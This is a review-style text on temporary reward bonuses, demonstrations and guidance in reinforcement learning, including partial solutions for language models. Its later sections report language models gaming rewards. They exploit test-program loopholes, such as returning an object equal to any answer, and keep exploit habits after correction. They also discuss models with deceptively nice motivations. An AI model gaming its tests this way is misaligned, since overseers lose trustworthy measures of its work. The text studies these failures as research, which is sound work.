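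An aided agent can therefore score highly even if it has learned nothing or has learned the wrong thing, so the only safe measure is how well it performs without the aid.

Brys and colleagues also turned the old policy into a potential-based bonus, which helped more slowly but caused no such drop. Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in the conversion method that Brys and colleagues used, so the guarantee cited for it does not hold as stated.

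Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* that sudden changes in the handover point can also do damage. Suppose the guide flies a rocket for 50 steps in one stage of training and 40 in the next. The rocket is falling fast, so the states in which the learner takes over may not overlap at all between the stages. Their algorithm, PPO, keeps no old experience, and they argue that such a jump can make it unlearn its current policy. Their method picks the handover point at random between zero and an upper limit, and lowers the limit a little whenever the success rate is high enough. Lowering the limit from 50 to 49, for example, leaves 98% of the range unchanged.

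In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the rocket starts about two kilometres up, falling at roughly 300 metres per second. It has to touch down within five metres of the target along each horizontal axis, at no more than one metre per second. The guide, a conventional controller, succeeded 8% of the time and the trained policy 97%, so the policy was not limited to its guide's level of performance. Jiang and colleagues also refined the reward and the rules for ending an episode, so the gain is not all due to the handover from guide to policy.

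*Action Shaping* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to predict whether withdrawing help will reduce performance. The researchers added a second output to a policy network during training, multiplied it by a learnable weight and dropped it at the end. When the main output layer could reproduce the combined action exactly by changing its own weights, the learnable weight rose and then fell back towards zero without any schedule. Dropping the second output then caused almost no average loss in performance across 20 control tasks. When the second output was a small nonlinear network that the main layer could not reproduce, dropping it reduced performance by 0.44 to 0.78 on a scale normalised for each task.

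The second output's contribution late in training indicated how much removing it would reduce performance. The agents learned this output themselves rather than receiving it from an expert, but a designer could check a guide in the same way, by measuring how much it still changes the learner's actions before removing it.

### A decaying pull towards a teacher

*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence about when to withdraw help. A student network acts in the environment and learns from the task reward, but it is also penalised when its action probabilities differ from those of a teacher, a network trained earlier. The teacher is like a DAgger expert with no limit on queries, since the program can query it in every state the student reaches.

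The students trained on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as finding a way through mazes. Their teacher was a smaller network that scored 39.7 on a scale where 100 means human level on every task.

| Weight of the pull towards the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1 throughout | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| 2 throughout | 39.6 | 40.8 |
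| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, all the students with a teacher performed about equally well, and all were well ahead of the one without. Those scores alone would have given a designer no reason to remove the pull toward the teacher. Yet the students that kept it stayed near the teacher's level and finished more than ten points behind a student that had never had a teacher.

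Slow withdrawal also seems to have done lasting harm. When the weight fell from 2 to 0 over four billion frames, the student then trained for six billion more on the task reward alone, but still finished slightly below the student without a teacher. Some of these differences may be chance, because each score averages the best three agents from a group that trained together, and Schmitt and colleagues did not repeat the experiment for each schedule. The gap between keeping the weight permanently and removing it early is too large for chance to explain.

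These students passed the Retention test. With automatic adjustment, the pull toward the teacher had almost vanished after two billion frames, when the score was 42.4, and the score then rose to 56.9. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agents' scores fell when their exploration bonus faded. This is probably because a competent teacher's behaviour earns the task reward, so the student has plenty of successes to reinforce after the teacher's influence ends.

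Schmitt and colleagues also trained a student with a specialist teacher for each task, which raised the final score to 73.8. In one game of laser tag against a single opponent, rewards were so rare that even the specialist had learned nothing, and the automatic adjustment soon cut that teacher's weight to zero. The student learned the game anyway, because another teacher had trained against three opponents, where rewards were far more frequent. The easier version of the task served the same purpose as a shaping bonus, without adding a bonus that would later have to be removed.

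An imitation term that stays on can hurt when the expert is poor. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without using the game score. The agents learned a reward from comparisons between short clips of play, and most also had human demonstrations. Those with demonstrations had a fixed penalty for valuing other actions above the expert's, so they were never entirely free to stop copying. Combining demonstrations with the learned reward beat pure imitation in seven games. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents without demonstrations made no progress. In the racing game Enduro, demonstrations lowered the final score, which Ibarz and colleagues attributed to the expert's relatively poor play.

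### One demonstration, from the end backwards

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, developed the backward training that Go-Explore later adapted. They recorded one game of Montezuma's Revenge with a score of 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They first trained the agent from a point near the end of the recording, then moved the starting point slightly earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point.

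The agent never received a reward for copying the recorded actions, so there was no imitation term to remove. The demonstration only determined where each attempt began, and by the end of training every attempt began at the start of the game. The agent scored 74,500, beating the demonstration by collecting more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about.

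Much of the agent's play still followed the demonstration. An agent started along one route learns to play that route well, and the task reward changes the route only where the agent happens to find something better. The agent was also sensitive to disturbances, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Go-Explore's policies did much better in similar conditions, but they had trained with such disturbances and on routes from several searches.

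The method performed much worse in Gravitar and Pitfall. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, training took about 50 billion frames, or two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

### Demonstrations that can stay

Some methods use demonstrations without changing the agent's objective, so there is nothing to withdraw later. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) kept demonstrations permanently in the agent's replay buffer, with the task reward recorded for each step. The agent learns values from these steps instead of copying them, so it need not repeat a demonstrator's clumsy detour.

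Koprulu and colleagues turn demonstrations into a potential. A state's potential is the sum of two estimates, one of how quickly the agent can reach some point on a demonstration and one of how quickly the demonstration gets from there to the goal. The first estimate comes from earlier data about how the environment behaves. Because the resulting bonus is potential-based, even a poor demonstration leaves the best policy unchanged. They give the goal a potential of 1 instead of zero. This is harmless as long as episodes end only at the goal, because it just makes success worth more.

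Because the bonus depends only on the expert's states, a person could push an object across a table by hand, and the robot could learn from where the object went.

### Partial solutions for language models

A language model trained with a reward for correct answers learns nothing from a problem it always fails. A developer with a worked solution can give the model the first part and let it finish, then gradually give it less of the solution.

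Suppose a problem has three stages, the model gets each one right 20% of the time, and it makes eight attempts per update. Without help, it solves the problem in 0.8% of attempts, so only about 6% of updates include at least one success. If the developer supplies the first two stages, it succeeds in 20% of attempts. Once it has learned the last stage to 90% reliability, the developer can supply only the first stage, and the success rate is 18%. Once it has learned the second stage equally well, the developer can remove the help, and the model starts at a 16% success rate.

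If the developer had withdrawn all the help after the first round of training, the success rate would have been 3.6%, and about three-quarters of the updates would have contained no success. Shortening the help in steps matters for the same reason as slowly moving the starting point back in a game.

The form of the help affects how much of the learned behaviour remains once the help is removed. A model that continues a partial solution practises from a position it can later reach by writing the same opening itself. If the hint is part of the question, however, the skill has to carry over to questions without one. A hint that gives away too much also lets the model work backwards from the answer, so its success rate with hints can rise without any improvement on unaided problems. This happened to the agents whose guide had no lasting effect on their estimates. A developer should therefore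 test the model without help to decide how fast to shorten it.

### Bonuses and demonstrations on the same tasks

Vecerik and colleagues compared demonstrations with a shaping bonus on four simulated insertion tasks, such as fitting a peg into a hole or a drive into a computer case. With a simple bonus for getting closer to the goal, the robot did not discover how to insert the part. It pressed the part against the outside of the socket, where the distance to the goal was small, and never explored around the opening. The researchers had to write a bonus with separate terms for reaching the opening and pushing the part in, and balance the two carefully.

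With this bonus, all the reinforcement-learning agents solved the tasks. An agent with 100 demonstrations and only the task reward did better than an agent with the bonus and no demonstrations, and almost as well as an agent with both. Collecting the demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. The trained agents usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the human demonstrator. Pure imitation did badly on every task. Demonstrations also beat the bonus on a real robot arm, but with only two runs.

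Rajeswaran and colleagues made a similar comparison on their four hand tasks. The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time the agent took to reach a 90% success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations and task reward | Shaping bonus | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never |
| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

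The policies trained with demonstrations also performed better when Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the size and weight of the ball. They think people's strategies are robust in ways that are hard to write into a reward.

In both studies the bonus stayed on throughout, so neither compares demonstrations with a bonus that the designer removes. The closest case is the pen task, where the demonstrations came from an agent trained for a long time on a shaping bonus, because turning a pen in virtual reality is hard without a sense of touch. A new agent then learned from those demonstrations and the task reward, without the bonus, about 29 times faster than an agent with the bonus. This figure leaves out the time spent training the first agent, but the bonus was still used successfully to produce trajectories and then discarded.

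Demonstrations seem better when someone can provide them, but a designer can create a bonus without knowing how to finish the task, as long as they can recognise progress. The table lists the main differences.

| Approach | What the human supplies | What bias remains | Can the result exceed its source? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary bonus | A rule that rewards progress or novelty | Habits from the search that the task reward does not correct | Yes, since the bonus sets no standard of performance | The agent exploits the bonus and never succeeds, or loses the behaviour after removal |
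| Retraining on self-found trajectories | A search method and a task reward | The kinds of route that the search happened to find | Yes, if the new policy can practise or combine routes | The search finds no successes, or only lucky ones |
| Pure imitation | Demonstrations, and answers to questions in DAgger | The expert's mistakes, speed and style | Seldom, and not by much | Errors compound, or the learner cannot do what the expert does |
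| Demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning | Demonstrations or a guide policy, and a task reward | The expert's route and style, where the task reward is indifferent | Yes, as with the rocket that landed 97% of the time after a guide that managed 8% | The help ends before the learner can manage alone, or lasts so long that the learner stays at the expert's level |

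## What removing bonuses does for the difficulty of specifying rewards

A designer who uses a temporary bonus must specify both a task reward that defines success and a bonus that guides the agent towards it. Any mistakes in the bonus become part of the goal if it stays on, so removing it leaves the task reward alone to define the goal.

Success is sometimes easy to define. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives the example of the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. Even so, its designers had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply, because Go rule sets disagree in rare cases. The team that trained agents to play Dota 2 could also define success as winning, but training with that reward alone was about ten times slower, so the agents needed guidance as well.

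Rewards were harder to specify for the racing game Gran Turismo, because the designers wanted an agent that won while respecting rules of sportsmanship that nobody has fully written down. Mathewson also recounts that a reward for progress round the track, meant as guidance, taught the agent to sit behind a fast opponent, so the designers added a reward for overtaking. A temporary progress reward might have made the overtaking reward unnecessary, but the designers would still have had to specify what sportsmanship requires.

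### What each premise asks of the designer

Removing bonuses makes rewards easier to specify mainly because of the Discovery premise. A temporary bonus has to produce successes, but it does not have to describe good behaviour. For example, the corridor bonus of 0.5 favoured shuttling but still led the agent to the goal.

Once the bonus is removed, behaviours are ranked by the task reward alone, which can expose a fault in that reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a task reward of 1 when its camera sees no dirt, plus a bonus of 0.2 for each piece it picks up. With ten pieces on the floor, cleaning earns up to 3, and turning the camera to the wall earns 1. Without the bonus, both earn 1, but turning the camera earns it sooner.

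Whether a network retains a behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, and it can forget the behaviour no matter how well the designer specified the reward for it. Removing bonuses after the initial search makes them easier to write, but it doesn't make success any easier to define.

### How experts get rewards wrong

This saves real effort, because guidance is hard to write. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

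The participants knew how the score worked. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the correct optimal policy, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% therefore failed to specify the task in general.

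One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. These values are sensible as ratings of how pleasant each state is, but they make the best policy to drink for ever and never eat. An agent can earn 0.3 at nearly every step by staying at the water and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again, and it loses reward on the way back to the water.

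According to Booth and colleagues, rating states one by one was the main cause of invalid rewards. In their study, 83% of participants did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The reward that sent the bicycle in circles also failed to account for how rewards add up.

A rating like this could still work as a temporary bonus. It draws the agent to the water, which it has to visit before it can eat, and drinking endlessly would no longer earn any reward once the bonus ended. The study didn't test this, because the agent's entire reward came from each participant's four numbers.

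Removing bonuses would not have helped with another common error, which was passing over a better reward function. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had already tried one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant tried a reward function that scored 138,092 over 5,000 episodes with the algorithm DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them, and the rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A bonus that produces successes for one learner may therefore produce none for another, so the designer has to test it on the learner that will use it.

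The first thing to check about a bonus is whether the agent needs one. 97% of the participants added guidance, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone. In a separate comparison of 107 reward functions, the score alone worked best for two of the four algorithms.

### Bonuses written by non-experts

Lee and colleagues tested whether HEPO, which raises the weight of the task reward when the agent falls behind a bonus-only policy, could make up for poor bonuses. They recruited 12 graduate students with varying experience in machine learning and robotics. Each had a short time to write a bonus that would teach a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet. The students could train an agent, watch videos of it and revise the bonus. Half worked with HEPO and half with PPO trained on the bonus alone, so the bonuses would not all suit one method.

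Lee and colleagues then trained agents on all 12 final bonuses. In the table, a score of 1 is the performance of an agent trained on the benchmark's own carefully engineered bonus. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Score | Chance of beating a bonus-only run |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus alone | 0.44 | 50% |
| Potential-based version of the bonus | 0.00 | 22% |
| Horizon method of Cheng and colleagues | 0.00 | 33% |
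| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better than the bonus alone with nine of the 12 bonuses. Two of the 12 had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Another bonus set the penalty on the arm's actions to 1, where the benchmark's designers had used 7.5.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to write a bonus quickly, but the comparison favours HEPO because its agents received the task reward and the bonus-only agents did not. Without a run on the simple sum of the task reward and the bonus, we can't tell how much of the gain came from HEPO's adjustable weight. HEPO also keeps the bonus on. The horizon method, the only one in the table that phases guidance out, scored zero. However, it needs an estimate of future return, and Lee and colleagues gave it the bonus for a single step instead.

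### When the task reward is wrong

An agent trained with no bonus optimises only the task reward, including any faults in it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, show how an agent can come to exploit such faults. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed. The test program had three loopholes, one of which let a solution pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. They measured the model's real performance with a complete set of tests that it did not train on.

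At first the model improved on both sets. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its score on the faulty tests rose to 0.86. A designer who judged the effect of removing a bonus by the task return would have seen steady progress.

Patching the reward may only lead policies to exploit different flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses, on examples of the tricks it had wrongly rewarded. The next policy found mostly different tricks, and its results on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising the exploits that a detector caught led policies to use exploits that it missed.

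DeepMind (2020) attributes failures of this kind to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. Better methods for removing bonuses improve only the algorithm. They could even help an agent find an exploit that it would never have reached otherwise.

### The reward engineering problem

Many tasks have no automated test of success. AI alignment researchers study an idealised version of this difficulty called the reward engineering problem. In this problem, an evaluator is more capable than the agent and makes good decisions. After each episode, the evaluator can use unlimited resources to study a full record of what the agent did, and must return a reward between 0 and 1. The problem is to design the evaluation so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

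There are three basic approaches:

- **Direct supervision.** The evaluator scores what the agent did. However, the agent may have information about its own action that the evaluator lacks. An agent asked for an original picture can copy one with small changes. Copying takes a single source, but to rule out copying, the evaluator would have to consider every picture in existence.
- **Imitation.** The evaluator performs the task and the agent earns reward for behaving similarly. The agent may be unable to do so, like the clumsy learner that could not stack blocks at the expert's speed. A program that judges similarity may also fail to recognise a copied picture.
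- **Inverse reinforcement learning.** The program infers a reward from the evaluator's behaviour and trains the agent on it. But an evaluator who always builds perfect towers never reveals how much stability is worth giving up for speed. If the inferred reward is simply a function that scores behaviour, it also has the weaknesses of direct supervision.

Temporary bonuses are added after any of these has produced a reward. They can help an agent whose attempts all score close to zero, but they don't make the evaluator better at detecting a copied picture.

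One proposed remedy for copying is to train the agent to explain its work, for instance by pointing out the pictures that its own most resembles. The designer has to keep the reward for useful explanations, even though it looks like guidance because the explanation isn't the product. Without that reward, the agent can stop explaining and fool the evaluator again. The same applies to rewards for anything else the evaluator needs to judge success.

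### Telling guidance from goals

Designers often add reward terms for things they want in their own right, such as penalties for harm. To identify these terms, a designer can imagine two runs that earn the same task reward but differ on the added term. If the designer prefers one run, the term belongs in the task reward. Otherwise, the term is guidance and can be removed.

| Added term | Do two equally successful runs still differ in value? | Decision |
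|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress round a race track | No, if only the result matters | Remove |
| Penalty for forcing a rival off the track | Yes | Keep |
| Reward for a realistic goalkeeping style | Yes, if the designer wants realism | Keep |
| Penalty for jerky movement | No in a game, yes on a robot that wears out | Depends on the use |

By this test, Bansal and colleagues were right to phase out the reward for standing and walking in sumo but keep the reward for realistic goalkeeping.

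A reward term that stays needs the right weight, so keeping one brings back some of the difficulty that removal avoids. If a delivery adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts 0.1, an agent that would otherwise get nothing will accept nine collisions to make one delivery. No removal schedule can correct that, because the designer has to decide how bad a collision is.

The test also relies on the designer to think of the right pair of runs. Someone who has never seen a robot carry soup quickly may not think to compare a run where it spills the soup with one where it keeps the soup level.

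### Two routes with the same reward

If the designer leaves a preference out of the task reward, a temporary bonus may determine which behaviour the agent favours. Suppose a robot can deliver parcels through a busy kitchen or along an empty corridor of the same length. A delivery by either route earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The bonus happened to favour the kitchen. When it ends, the robot delivers through the kitchen in 15% of attempts and along the corridor in 5%, and it fails in the other 80%.

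It seems that training on the task reward should at least leave this three-to-one ratio alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it usually makes the ratio more extreme. They analyse an idealised learner that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. For two outcomes with probabilities p and q,

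rate of change of log(p/q) = p × (advantage of the first) − q × (advantage of the second)

where the advantage is the outcome's reward minus the current average. If f is the failure rate, the average reward here is 1 − f, so both routes have an advantage of f. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows at a rate of f(p − q). The route that the robot already uses more often gains on the other, although both earn the same.

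Solving the equations for this example gives:

| Success rate | Share of deliveries through the kitchen |
|---|---|
| 20%, when the bonus ends | 75% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 97% |

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse onto one outcome inevitable. When the rewards are equal, though, it can be very slow for a robot that rarely fails, because the drift is proportional to the failure rate.

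Many algorithms also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward for outcome y and β is the strength of the penalty. Since the two routes have the same R, their ratio stays as it was in the reference. If the reference is the policy at the moment of removal, that ratio is three to one. The penalty prevents collapse, but it preserves what the bonus chose. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report a similar tendency without an explicit penalty. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on fresh experience favours those closest to the starting policy.

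Even when a bonus leaves no preference, the result can still be unbalanced. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small experiment with three equally correct answers. Training collapsed onto whichever answer started out more likely. When all three started equally likely, it still collapsed onto one of them in all five runs, but which one could differ from run to run.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found the same pattern in language models. They built problems with several correct solutions, such as different ways to colour a graph, and measured how often two correct answers from a model used different solutions. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a three-billion-parameter model was less varied after reinforcement learning than before. In the starkest case, it had solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than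 one way, and training cut this to as few as 22.

They explain that this is hard to reverse because a solution that becomes rare seldom appears among the model's attempts, so training seldom reinforces it. To fix this, they stored one example of each solution and trained on all the stored examples equally, which improved both accuracy and variety. This method would preserve the robot's corridor route if the search had found it at least once. It would also preserve the kitchen route, so a designer who doesn't want the robot to disturb people still has to specify that in the task reward.

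### Which motivations training reinforces

Two policies can also differ in ways that no record of their actions shows. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that a language model in training explores motivations as well as actions. They use "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the model, not feelings. These features affect the model's behaviour and stay much the same from one environment to another.

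Riché and colleagues argue from the fact that many motivations lead to the same actions. A model that is nice and one that is deceptively nice behave alike during training and earn the same reward. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, so the motivations that grow are those that happen to be active during exploration. Riché and colleagues therefore want developers to steer exploration, for example with instructions that are present only during training. They expect this to last better than restrictions on actions, because a model with good motives can earn just as much reward, so training is less likely to undo the steering.

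If they are right, a temporary bonus could affect a model's motivations the same way it affected the robot's route. They cite a finding that training on correct outcomes can still increase reward hacking when the reasoning behind those outcomes is largely about exploits. Training on stored successes could then pass on both the habits and the reasoning that a bonus encouraged.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for the claim that framing affects what carries over. The researchers added a sentence to the training problems telling the model that the test would pass if it did the task without errors. Two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, learned to exploit a loophole in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the sentence, the exploits almost disappeared. However, the models may simply have learned to respond to the sentence as a cue.

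Riché and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A model might learn to describe its motives favourably while something else drives its behaviour. Heavy training might produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't depend on the model's character. Motivations might also be a human interpretation of patterns in the actions, in which case there would be nothing separate to steer. They concede that no existing experiment separates the effect of motivations from that of actions.

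The last objection matters most here. Researchers can show that training concentrates on one route or graph colouring because they can count the alternatives, but nobody has a comparable count for motivations. Rewarding good reasoning directly might teach a model to write reasoning that only looks good.

### Habits that outlast a corrected reward

Beigi and colleagues ran the closest experiment to removing a harmful bonus and observing what remains. At step 180 of training on the faulty tests, about 40% of the model's answers were exploits, which passed the faulty tests but failed the complete ones. The researchers copied the model and continued training the copies on different rewards.

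Training one copy on the complete tests quickly corrected it, at least in its visible behaviour. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%, and honest solutions recovered.

The researchers also asked each copy to assess a fixed set of exploits. They counted how often the copy identified the solution as wrong, predicted that the faulty tests would accept it, and explained why. The corrected copy did all three for about 73% of the exploits, almost the same as before the correction. When they returned it to the faulty tests after 80 steps, exploits made up 25% of its answers after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

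Part of that speed-up can be explained without a hidden habit. The model still used exploits in 3% of its answers, so training could reinforce them from the start, whereas the original model first had to discover them. Knowing how an exploit works is also different from being inclined to use it, and a good programmer should be able to spot one. The result matters most to a designer who plans to bring back a flawed bonus later in training.

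Blocking two of the three loopholes worked less well than correcting the whole reward. The model switched to the remaining loophole and, within 60 steps, exploited it in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which loophole was left. Training on random rewards did erase the model's ability to explain exploits, which fell from 74% towards about 15%, but random rewards can't teach programming.

Training on stored outputs can spread a habit beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that didn't. The reward applied only when the model was using that personality, but during training the mentions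 rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't.

Goblins then appeared in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. A designer who reuses outputs from a bonus-trained model should therefore check them for unwanted habits as well as for success. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the case doesn't show how long the habit lasts after a correction.

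Training a new policy from scratch on the corrected reward avoids carrying over behaviour learned under the original one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports doing this with a learned correction to a faulty reward, and the new policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used to learn the correction, so the repaired reward still had a fault that a policy could learn to exploit.
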